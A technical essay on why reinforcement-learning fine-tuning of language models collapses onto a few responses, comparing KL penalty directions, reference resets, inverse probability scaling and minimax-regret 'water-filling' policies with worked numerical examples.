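KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, is the reverse direction, and many researchers blame it for collapse. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), for example, describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and calls for other divergences in training with checkable rewards.

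The idea comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. When we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, it settles on one peak if we minimize reverse KL and spreads over both if we minimize forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this contrast depends on the bell curve being too simple. A distribution flexible enough to have two peaks matches both under either divergence, and a language model is that flexible.

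They also point out that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ has two high peaks, a flexible policy that reaches the optimum has them too. If $\pi^*$ has only one, the policy collapses onto it because that maximizes the penalized reward.

Reversing the penalty to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ produces a different optimum:

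$$\pi_i = \frac{\lambda\, \pi_{0,i}}{\Lambda - \hat r_i}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference policy's ratio unchanged. For unequal rewards, the next table compares the two penalties on the four responses, with a uniform reference policy.

| Response | Reward | Reverse, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Forward, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Reverse, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Forward, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
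|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 72.1% | 73.0% | 99.995% | 96.7% |
| Second | 0.9 | 26.5% | 18.6% | 0.005% | 2.4% |
| Third | 0.6 | 1.3% | 5.8% | under 0.001% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.01% | 2.7% | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

At the lower weight, the forward penalty leaves the second response about 500 times as much probability as the reverse penalty does, though still very little. At the higher weight, it leaves the second response less than the reverse penalty does and gives the difference to the two bad responses. So the direction of the penalty matters, but forward KL doesn't reliably keep probability on near-best answers.

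Experiments are consistent with this account. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward penalty kept the model more random than was useful. *SAGE* (2026) kept reverse KL but reshaped the reference distribution, and the model then did better on hard mathematics problems, both with one attempt and with several. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) describes a benefit of mode-seeking, which is that training can move one part of a model's behavior toward higher reward and leave other knowledge alone. His argument concerns what a model remembers across tasks, though, and a model can keep its knowledge while giving only one answer to each prompt.

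GX-Chen and colleagues tested their explanation on a task with two correct answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer a reward of 1. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the initial model favored.

$\pi^*$ alone can't explain this. With equal rewards, $\pi^*$ keeps the initial ratio between the answers, so every run should have kept producing both, and the few that converged to 2 should have produced 1 more often than 2. The training process must have contributed.

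Their remedy changes the rewards so that $\pi^*$ is even. For any sampled response $y$ above a quality threshold, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA) replaces the reward with

$$\hat r(z) + \lambda\big(\log \pi_0(z) - \log \pi_0(y)\big)$$

where $z$ is the good response that the reference policy gives most often. The second term cancels the reference policy's preference, so all responses above the threshold become equally likely at the optimum. On the number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

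### Common responses learn faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens along the way. They give each response an adjustable number, its logit, and set the policy's probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the ratio between two responses changes at the rate

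$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i a_i - \pi_j a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, its reward minus the policy's average. The update depends on each response's probability because a response contributes to training only when the policy produces it. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

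The advantages shrink as training succeeds, which Sinha and colleagues overlook when they conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. The ratio between the correct answers' probabilities starts at 1.5. Solving the equation gives a ratio of about 4.8 when the policy is wrong 1% of the time and about 38 when it is wrong 0.01% of the time. Exact training does make the probabilities of equally good answers diverge, but a developer who stops at a realistic error rate would still see both answers.

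Real training is noisier because each update uses a small group of samples. If a group happens to contain only one of the correct answers, only that answer becomes more likely. This would explain how some runs in the number task could settle on the answer that was initially less common.

Training can also favor an answer because there are more ways to reach it. In a small grid world, Sinha and colleagues set up two destinations with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training. By the end, nearly all its samples went to the destination with 35 paths, even though it was still receiving a bonus for randomness. For a language model, the equivalent would be an answer that it can phrase or derive in many ways.

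### How the best response can vanish while reward rises

The same dynamics can suppress a response that is strictly better than the rest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this through response coverage. For one prompt, this is the inverse of the probability that the policy produces the best response, which equals the average number of samples needed to see it once. A low number means good coverage. Response coverage depends on what the policy produces, whereas data coverage depends on what people compared.

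Their example has a best response with reward 1, a runner-up with reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$, and at least $1/\varepsilon$ other responses with reward 0, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. The initial model gives the best response one time in six and the runner-up one time in three, while the zero-reward responses share the remaining half. The best response is easy to find by sampling, since 26 attempts will include it with more than 99% probability.

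They then train with REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, using exact gradients. At the start, the average reward is about 0.5, so both good responses have an advantage of about 0.5. Multiplying the advantage by each response's probability gives logit updates of 0.083 for the best response and 0.167 for the runner-up. Each worthless response is so rare that its logit barely moves. The worthless responses lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit rises, which reduces the probability of every other response, including the best one.

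Suppose the top two rewards were equal and the worthless responses extremely numerous. The gradient equations would then keep the best response's probability below two-thirds of the worthless responses' combined probability. By the time that combined probability fell to 1%, the best response's probability would be below 0.67%, down from 17% at the start. Expected reward still rises throughout training, because the runner-up replaces the worthless responses.

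The small difference in reward between the top two eventually reverses the process, but it may take extremely long. Huang and colleagues prove that before the policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and stays there, the number of samples needed to see the best response must exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\, e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the best response becomes rarer than one in 380. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it becomes rarer than one in 10 billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps at the highest learning rate the theorem allows.

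A KL penalty toward the initial model doesn't prevent this. For the policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the penalty's weight can be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$. A penalty that weak starts to counteract this only when the best response is already extremely rare.

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a policy stuck on the runner-up gives up only 0.003 of the reward used in training, and few developers would notice or care. The theorem is also of little use for larger gaps, since its bound is close to trivial for $\varepsilon$ above 0.01. But the neglect matters to someone who doubts the learned reward, because a response this close to the top is the kind that could be much better than its score, and the policy now hardly ever gives it.

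Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a larger reward gap, so that the response training suppressed was clearly better than the runner-up. The best response had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of one in 16, while the runner-up had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of one in three. Under REINFORCE, expected reward stalled for a long time and took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99.

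### Resetting the reference policy

Their remedy is to keep moving the reference policy. Training proceeds in rounds, and at the start of each round the latest policy becomes the new reference. A strong KL penalty then keeps each round's changes small. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is

$$\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{t\hat r/\lambda}$$

Each round multiplies a response's weight by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, however rare the response is. The best response's weight therefore grows relative to the runner-up's from the first round, when ordinary training would make it shrink relative to the runner-up's.

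Huang and colleagues prove that if each round's solution is close enough to optimal, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most $\lambda \log(2C)/T$, where $C$ is the initial model's coverage number. With $C = 6$ and $\lambda = 1$, about 250 rounds are enough to get within 0.01. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces the best responses at least half as often as the initial model did. In the larger-gap example, resetting every 100 steps reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps, while resetting every 10 steps reached it after 520.

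The full guarantees, which also cover the number of training steps and samples, apply to a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features and treats each response as a single unit. Training for several models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, already resets the reference policy, so the theory partly explains existing practice. But many training runs take only one to four steps between resets, far fewer than the theory implies.

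Resets protect the response with the highest reward, but not the ones just below it. The formula for $\pi_t$ is the KL-penalized optimum with weight $\lambda/t$, so each additional round has the same effect as lowering the penalty. Starting from a uniform policy over the four responses with $\lambda = 1$, the second response has 26.5% of the probability after 10 rounds and 0.005% after 100. Resets make the top-scoring answer much easier to find, but with continued training they also lead the policy to give that answer nearly every time.

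### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues try to remove the advantage that common responses have. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each response's reward by its current probability, which cancels the probability in the update. Training then comes to rest when each response's probability is proportional to its reward:

$$\pi_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

In practice, the method samples a group of responses and divides each response's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. A lower limit on that frequency prevents extremely large rewards.

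They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known set of valid hypotheses. The score is the share of valid hypotheses that a trained language model finds within a fixed number of samples.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs for genetic data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

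These are large gains, averaged over five runs. FlowRL, a method designed to preserve variety, scored at most 27% on any task. But the gains depend on the settings. On causal graphs, training with groups of four samples reached only 17.6%, barely above GRPO. The best result came from groups of 16 with a frequency limit of 0.2, the highest tested, so a rare outcome's reward was multiplied by at most five.

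The evidence from drug design is weaker. With 10,000 evaluations on one task, the method found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules and the standard REINVENT algorithm found 5,695. With 5,000 evaluations on a second task, the method found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT with the same two reward functions, and it found 5,433 molecules on their second task. They must have allowed more evaluations, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but comparing the method with a baseline that found only one molecule is probably a poor test.

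Making probability proportional to reward has a more basic problem when the reward is learned, because the shares depend on where zero falls on the scale. The four responses in the running example would get 38%, 35%, 23% and 4% of the probability. Adding 5 to every score would change those shares to 27%, 26%, 25% and 23%, even though it wouldn't change the predictions of people's choices. Proportional shares make sense only if zero reward means a response is worthless, as it does when a program checks answers. They can also give most of the probability to low-scoring answers if there are many of them. A thousand answers scoring 0.1 each would together get 40 times as much probability as the first three responses combined.

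The method also doesn't work for outcomes that never appear in a sampled group. It needs a way to tell whether two samples are the same outcome, which is easy for causal graphs but hard for essays.

An older forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributed the problem to the learning rule. It proposed limiting the total reinforcement an action can receive. Once the model accurately predicts an action's value, choosing that action again produces no update. The post's example used a small table of actions, not a language model.

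### When lost variety means lost good answers

Standard measures of variety don't distinguish between these cases. Entropy, for example, is high when a policy spreads its probability widely. The example policy, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, has an entropy of 0.42. A policy that gives the first response 90% of the time and the second 10% is better here, because it gives the second response five times as often and never gives the two bad ones. Yet its entropy is only 0.33, which makes it look more collapsed.

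Different measures of diversity can also disagree about whether the same training run raised or lowered it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model on open-ended requests. GRPO increased the variety of word sequences from 0.413 to 0.497, lowered the variety of meanings from 0.220 to 0.193, and left the number of distinct kinds of answer about the same, at 3.96 compared with 4.01. The forward-KL version of MARA raised that number to 4.62, though each of these counts has a standard error of about 0.25, and it did not restore any of the lost variety of meanings.

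For tasks with checkable answers, a better test is to let the model try several times. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, which gives it a 97% chance of solving each one within ten attempts. If training raises the success rate to 100% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average success rises from 30% to 50% with one attempt but falls from 97% to 50% with ten. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that this combination is common in training with checkable rewards. It is clear evidence that the model has lost good answers, because more sampling no longer finds solutions that the earlier model could reach.

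If a model succeeds as often as before when given many attempts, the lost variety was probably mistakes or different routes to the same answer. The TruthfulQA result is ambiguous because a model whose answers to a factual question all mean the same thing may have learned the truth or may be repeating a misconception.

Open-ended writing has no such test. A story about Elias and a lighthouse may be as good as any other, and a reader who sees it once loses nothing. Repetition does harm when thousands of people get the same story, or when a developer trains the next model on the outputs. A reward that scores each response separately can't measure this harm.

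For learned rewards, developers could check for neglected outputs by sampling from the model as it was before reward training, having people or a separate reward model rate the responses, and computing how much probability the trained model still gives to the best ones. Training is supposed to make poorly rated responses less likely, but if it also greatly lowers the probability of responses rated about as highly as the trained model's most likely response, it has made the model neglect good answers, regardless of how the overall entropy changed. For long texts, developers would have to group responses by meaning first.

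## How much probability a near-best output should keep

For fixed learned rewards and a fixed error budget, worst-case regret determines exactly how much probability a good response should keep. A developer can't work out this amount just from knowing that training cut the response's probability from 30% to 2%. In the running example, a budget of 0.5 gives a 60/40 split between the top two responses.

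### Deriving the water-filling policy

Under a total budget, a policy's worst-case regret is $\delta$ plus the largest index $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$, minus the policy's expected learned reward. Wang and colleagues turn the search for the best policy into a linear program by writing $t$ for the largest index:

$$\max_{\pi,\,t} \; \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \ge \hat r_i - \delta \pi_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

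Suppose we have already chosen $t$. Each constraint then sets a minimum probability:

$$\pi_i \ge \frac{(\hat r_i - t)_+}{\delta}$$

Here $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A response that scores below $t$ needs no probability, and one that scores above $t$ needs probability in proportion to how far above $t$ it scores. Any probability left over should go to the top-scoring response, because that adds the most expected reward. The only remaining choice is $t$.

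Lowering $t$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ reduces the worst-case regret by $\epsilon$, but it also has a cost. Each lower-ranked response above the threshold now needs $\epsilon/\delta$ more probability, which has to come from the top response. Moving that much probability to response $i$ loses $(\hat r_1 - \hat r_i)\,\epsilon/\delta$ of expected reward. Call the responses above the threshold active. Lowering the threshold then pays only while the active responses' gaps to the top score sum to less than the budget:

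$$\sum_{i:\, \hat r_i > t} (\hat r_1 - \hat r_i) < \delta$$

The threshold also can't fall so far that the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1, which requires

$$\sum_i (\hat r_i - t)_+ \le \delta$$

The best threshold, $t^*$, is the lowest one we can reach before hitting either limit. The resulting policy is

$$\pi_i = \frac{(\hat r_i - t^*)_+}{\delta} \ \text{ for } i \ge 2, \qquad \pi_1 = 1 - \sum_{i \ge 2} \pi_i$$

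Wang and colleagues call this a water-filling policy and compare $t^*$ to a water level. As the error budget grows, the level falls and more responses lie above it.

For a budget of 0.5, suppose that only the first two responses are active. The probability limit gives $(1.0 - t) + (0.9 - t) = 0.5$, so $t = 0.7$. The third response scores 0.6, which is below the threshold, as assumed, and the active gaps sum to only 0.1. The second response gets probability $(0.9 - 0.7)/0.5 = 0.4$. The table gives the policy for this budget and three others.

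| Error budget | Threshold | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Learned reward | Worst-case regret | Regret of always giving the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −0.35 | 0.3375 | 0.3125 | 0.2375 | 0.1125 | 0.77 | 2.88 | 3.90 |

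With a budget of 0.5, hedging loses 0.04 of learned reward but lowers the worst-case regret by 0.16. If the budget were 0.05, hedging would lose reward without lowering the regret, because an error that small can't close the gap of 0.1 between the top two responses, and the first would be the best under every allowed reward.

When only two responses are active and their scores differ by $g$, the lower-scoring one gets

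$$\pi_2 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{g}{\delta}\right)$$

The second response's share is zero until the budget exceeds the gap, then rises quickly, but never reaches one half. The example policy gives this response 2%, which would be right only for a budget of about 0.104. If the errors could be noticeably larger than the gap, the response should get far more.

Minimizing worst-case regret doesn't always require hedging. Fiechtner and Blanchet show that if the loss is smooth and one decision is clearly best under the believed distribution, the regret-robust decision barely moves from it when the budget is small. Value-robust decisions typically move in proportion to the budget. For one class of quadratic losses, the original decision minimizes worst-case regret whatever the budget. In the reward problem, the case for hedging depends on whether a plausible reward error could make a near-best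 response the best one.

A budget of 4 allows errors more than four times the range of the four scores. The policy then gives the worst response 11% of the time. That follows if errors can be that large, but a developer who needed such a large budget would do better to replace the reward model.

### Comparison with a KL penalty

A KL penalty also spreads probability, but choosing its weight well does not reproduce water-filling. With a uniform reference policy, the penalized optimum gives the first two responses the same 3-to-2 odds as water-filling when $e^{0.1/\lambda} = 1.5$, or $\lambda \approx 0.247$. That policy gives the four responses about 53%, 35%, 10% and 1%.

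The KL policy's expected learned reward is 0.911, against 0.96 for water-filling, and its worst-case regret at a budget of 0.5 is 0.325, against 0.24. The extra loss comes mostly from giving the third response 10% probability, which provides almost no protection. If that response were underrated by the full 0.5, the KL policy's regret would be 0.137 and the water-filling policy's 0.140. Other errors cause more regret than that, so the probability is better placed on the top two responses.

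Under the KL penalty, a score gap multiplies the odds between two responses, whereas under water-filling the probabilities of two active responses differ by their score gap divided by $\delta$, and responses below the threshold get zero probability. Water-filling also does not depend on the reference policy. If the reference had given the second response only 2%, the KL optimum would have kept it rare, but its water-filling share would still be 40%.

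The chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues proposed is a closer match. When the probability limit is the one that stops the threshold, the water-filling policy also maximizes

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \frac{\delta}{2} \sum_i \pi_i^2$$

Up to a constant, the second term is a chi-squared penalty with a uniform reference policy and a weight of $\delta/n$, which is 0.125 for the four responses and a budget of 0.5. A penalty designed for pessimism can therefore produce exactly the same policy as minimizing regret if the reference is uniform. With a real language model as the reference, the two policies differ because only the penalized one depends on the reference.

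### Spreading probability in order to learn

Researchers on bandit problems have their own formula for how often to choose an option that looks slightly worse than the best. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, analyze an algorithm called SquareCB for a learner that gathers its own data. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a user's request, and predicts the reward of each of $K$ actions. It samples one action, observes the actual reward of that action alone, and updates its predictions. The sampling rule, which Abe and Long proposed in 1999, is inverse-gap weighting. In terms of rewards, every action except the one with the highest prediction gets probability

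$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{\mu + \gamma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_i)}$$

and the action that looks best gets the rest. Here $\mu$ is a constant, usually equal to $K$, and a larger $\gamma$ means less exploration.

A rough calculation explains the form of this rule. Foster and Rakhlin analyze each round as a game against an adversary who picks the true rewards. The adversary gains the learner's regret but pays $\gamma/4$ times the squared prediction error, averaged over the actions the learner samples. An error of size $e$ on action $i$ therefore costs the adversary about $\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\pi_i e^2$, which is very little if the learner rarely tries that action. If the error makes action $i$ the best, the adversary's net gain is roughly

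$$e - (\hat r_1 - \hat r_i) - \tfrac{\gamma}{4}\pi_i e^2$$

This is largest at $e = 2/(\gamma\pi_i)$, where it equals $1/(\gamma\pi_i)$ minus the gap. Setting that amount equal for every action gives the inverse-gap formula. Water-filling likewise makes the index $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ equal for all active responses when no probability is left over. The reward problem penalizes the adversary equally for an error of a given size on any response, while the bandit problem penalizes errors more on actions the learner samples more often, because sampling reveals those errors and lets the learner correct them.

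With $\mu = 4$ and $\gamma = 10$, inverse-gap weighting gives the first response almost the same probability as water-filling does. The table compares the policies under a fixed learned reward and an error budget of 0.5.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Learned reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-filling | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.240 |
| KL penalty | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.911 | 0.325 |
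| Inverse-gap weighting | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.861 | 0.439 |
| Always the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

As a final policy, inverse-gap weighting does worse than never exploring, because it gives a fifth of its probability to the third and fourth responses, which are poor unless the predictions are badly wrong.

A bandit learner accepts this loss because each trial improves later predictions. Foster and Rakhlin prove that over $T$ rounds, SquareCB's total regret is at most on the order of

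$$\sqrt{K\,T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ is the total squared prediction error beyond that of the best predictor in the chosen class. If this error grows slowly, the average regret per round goes to zero. The best $\gamma$ rises with the planned number of rounds, so a longer run needs less exploration in each one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) adds that the algorithm has the best possible worst-case regret for a class of predictors whenever its prediction method is the best possible for that class.

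None of this applies to a language model trained against a fixed learned reward. Sampling the third response more often only returns the same reward model score of 0.6, and its true reward remains uncertain until somebody judges it.

### Dividing patients between two treatments

Economists who study medical and social policy have a formula that exactly matches water-filling when there are two options. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who must give each patient in a population treatment A or B. Even unlimited data of the available kind would show only that A's average outcome lies between $L_A$ and $U_A$, and B's between $L_B$ and $U_B$. Neither treatment is certain to be better, and the planner can give B to a fraction $z$ of the patients.

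If B turns out as good as possible and A as bad as possible, the patients who got A lose $U_B - L_A$ each, so the regret is $(1-z)(U_B - L_A)$. In the opposite case, the regret is $z(U_A - L_B)$. Raising $z$ lowers one of these and raises the other, so the largest regret is smallest when they are equal:

$$z = \frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A) + (U_A - L_B)}$$

Suppose the true reward of each of the first two responses is within 0.25 of its score. The first reward then lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and the second between 0.65 and 1.15. The formula gives the second response a share of $0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4$ and a worst-case regret of 0.24. A total error budget of 0.5 gives the same share and regret.

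Manski argues for dividing the patients between treatments A and B because it balances two possible mistakes. Giving everyone A avoids any loss from wrongly choosing B, but if A is worse, every patient gets the worse treatment. In this setting, a planner who maximizes the worst-case outcome instead gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound, just as a value-robust policy under a cap always gives the first response.

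*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports a similar result when the uncertainty comes from missing outcome data. The minimax-regret rule gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better under every possible pattern of missing outcomes. Otherwise, it gives each treatment to a positive fraction of people.

The condition changes when the planner also faces sampling noise. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a planner whose experiment may not measure exactly the effect that matters. If the possible mismatch is small relative to the sampling precision, the planner minimizes worst-case regret by following the experiment's result outright. If the mismatch is larger, the planner does so by randomizing, and if it is severe, by ignoring the data. The water-filling policy similarly shifts from always giving the top response to giving every response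 equally often as the budget grows.

Choosing responses for users is like choosing treatments for patients in that each person receives only one of the options. A policy that gives the second response 40% of the time limits the average loss over everyone who sends the same prompt. That is enough if the goal is good average quality, but a user who gets the worse response doesn't benefit from the hedging.

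### The rewording test

How often a model gives an answer shouldn't depend on how many wordings that answer is divided into, but under the water-filling policy it does. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the only responses are one that scores 1.0 and several wordings of a second answer that all score 0.9.

| Wordings of the second answer | Probability of each wording | Total for the second answer | Sum of active gaps if all are active | Worst-case regret |
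|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.384 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

As the number of wordings grows, the second answer's share rises until the policy gives it twice as often as the better-scoring answer, then drops to zero. The analysis treats each wording as a separate response that might be underrated on its own. To lower the worst-case regret, the policy has to give more probability to every wording at once, and each unit of probability moved from the first response lowers the expected score by 0.1. With five wordings, the gaps sum to 0.5, which equals the budget, so the formula's hedge does as well as always giving the first response. With six, they sum to 0.6, which exceeds the budget, so hedging loses more than it gains.

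This case is also a counterexample to a remark by Wang and colleagues that every response becomes active once $\delta$ exceeds the sum of $\hat r_i - \hat r_n$, where $\hat r_n$ is the lowest score. With six wordings, that sum is only 0.1 and $\delta$ is five times as large, but none of the wordings is active. Wang and colleagues consider only the limit on total probability. For every response to be active, the gaps to the top score, $\hat r_1 - \hat r_i$, must also sum to at most $\delta$.

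The theorem includes this condition, so the error doesn't affect the optimal policy. It does affect anyone who uses the simpler formula given with the remark, $\pi_i = 1/n + (\hat r_i - \bar r)/\delta$, where $\bar r$ is the average score. For the six wordings, that formula gives each a probability of 11.4% and a worst-case regret of 0.411, slightly worse than not hedging. In the original example with four responses, the two sums are 2.2 and 1.4, so the remark is correct there.

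Having several wordings for each answer also causes trouble. If both answers have $m$ equally good wordings, the second answer's total share is $0.5 - 0.1m$ until it reaches zero. Its share is 40% with one wording each, 30% with two and zero with five. Keeping it at 40% would require a budget that grows in proportion to the number of wordings. In a language model, where an answer can have thousands of wordings, a fixed budget over exact texts would make the policy give no probability to even a very close runner-up. A very large budget would instead push the policy toward producing every possible text equally often, and most possible texts are gibberish.

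Capping each error instead of limiting the total doesn't help, because it leads to the same policies. Applying the budget to whole answers does help, as with the adversary's target, assuming all wordings of an answer share the same error. The second answer then gets 40% in total, and the policy can divide that among the wordings in any way. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to dividing probability among distinct answers, but a poor one for dividing it among texts.

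### The Bayesian objection

Someone willing to put probabilities on the possible true rewards does not need a mixture of responses. Only each response's average reward under those probabilities matters, so always giving the response with the highest average is optimal.

Suppose the second response is worth 1.4 with probability $q$ and its learned reward of 0.9 otherwise, while the first is worth its learned reward of 1.0. The second response's average reward is then $0.9 + 0.5q$, which exceeds 1.0 when $q$ is above 0.2. If $q$ is 0.1, the 60/40 policy earns 0.98 on average, less than the 1.00 from always giving the first response. If $q$ is 0.3, the 60/40 policy earns 1.02, less than the 1.05 from always giving the second.

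Measuring regret instead of reward doesn't justify hedging. Anderson and Zachary (2022) note in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that minimizing expected regret leads to the same decision as minimizing expected cost, because the best achievable result in each scenario doesn't depend on the planner's choice. A careful Bayesian would also correct the scores for the optimizer's curse before comparing them, which the water-filling formula doesn't do.

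The usual reply is that nobody has a credible prior. Manski recommends minimax regret as one reasonable criterion for decision makers without one. Here the Bayesian choice depends entirely on whether $q$ is above or below 0.2, and a developer may have no good way to tell. The 60/40 policy limits the shortfall to 0.24 under every allowed reward.

No policy has a lower worst-case regret than the 60/40 policy. Suppose the adversary raises the first response's reward to 1.5 with probability 0.4, and otherwise raises the second's to 1.4. Both responses are then worth 1.2 on average, while someone who knew which error had occurred would average 1.44. Every policy therefore has an expected regret of at least 0.24, and its worst-case regret can't be lower than its expected regret. A Bayesian with this prior would be indifferent between the two responses and could choose either one every time, but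 only the 60/40 split has a regret of 0.24 in each case.

Anderson and Zachary doubt that minimax rules avoid arbitrary judgments. In a problem with $n$ continuous decision variables, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the minimax choice, so the planner has replaced arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. Their criticism applies here. The 60/40 split depends only on the cases in which the first response is worth 1.5 or the second is worth 1.4, and both numbers come from the budget. With a budget of 0.2, the second response's share would be 25%. Choosing $\delta$ therefore has much the same effect as choosing a prior, but with less guidance from the data.

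They also give some evidence that minimax regret can do almost as well on average as a Bayesian rule that uses the scenarios' probabilities. They simulated decisions among three options with two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimizing the worst regret to 0.329. The Bayesian rule, which minimizes the average cost, would have got 0.325. But equal probabilities are the most favorable case for minimax regret, because it treats the scenarios alike.

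The Bayesian argument also assumes that a regret of 0.4 is exactly twice as bad as a regret of 0.2. If large regrets matter more than in proportion, a Bayesian hedges too. Take the same two cases, but suppose that the first response is worth 1.5 with probability 0.8 and the second is worth 1.4 with probability 0.2. Minimizing expected regret means always giving the first response. Minimizing expected squared regret means giving the second response 10% of the time, because

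$$0.8\,(0.6z)^2 + 0.2\,\big(0.4(1-z)\big)^2$$

is smallest at $z = 0.1$.

Squaring has a similar effect in treatment choice. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that the minimax rule for squared regret always divides the population between treatments, however narrow the range of possible effects, while the rule for ordinary regret does so only if that range is wide enough. How much a developer should hedge therefore depends on the size of the possible errors and on how the developer weighs a large loss against several small ones.

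### When the menu changes the choice

Another objection, which Anderson and Zachary point out and researchers have recognized since Savage's 1951 paper, is that minimax regret violates what decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Most people would expect that if they prefer tea to coffee, adding juice to the menu shouldn't make them prefer coffee. But minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in each scenario, so a new option can change the regret of all the old ones even if nobody chooses it.

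In the rewording test, for example, the policy gives the second answer 40% of the time when only one wording of it is available. Adding five more wordings, none of which the policy ever gives, reduces the original wording's probability to zero and so changes the choice between the two original responses.

Minimax regret can also produce circular preferences when one compares options two at a time. Suppose option X is worth 3, 2 and 1 in three scenarios, option Y is worth 1, 3 and 2, and option Z is worth 2, 1 and 3. Choosing X over Y risks a regret of at most 1, while choosing Y over X risks 2, so X is better. By the same reasoning, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. When one compares all three at once, each has a worst-case regret of 2, and choosing among them at random with equal probability reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1.

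Anderson and Zachary worry that firms bidding for a public project could exploit this dependence on the menu. For one prompt, the set of possible texts is fixed, so nobody can add an option. But someone still has to decide which texts count as the same answer, and the rewording test shows how much can depend on that decision.

Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Adding new options can't change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good as all the new ones. That old option can differ between scenarios. A response that scores more than $\delta$ below the top can never become the best, so adding it leaves the policy unchanged.

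The same condition explains why grouping works. If all wordings of an answer share one error, a new wording can never beat those already on the menu, so it can't change the balance between answers. The condition doesn't apply if each wording can have its own error, because a new wording might then be the best response. The menu objection therefore applies to the reward problem mostly because every text is treated as a separate option. Adding a distinct answer with a score near the top would still change the policy, but that seems reasonable, because the new answer might really be better than the others.

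### Hedging an answer and keeping an option open

A near-best response may be worth some probability because it might be the better answer for today's users, or because trying it could help a developer find out whether it is. These two reasons justify different amounts of probability.

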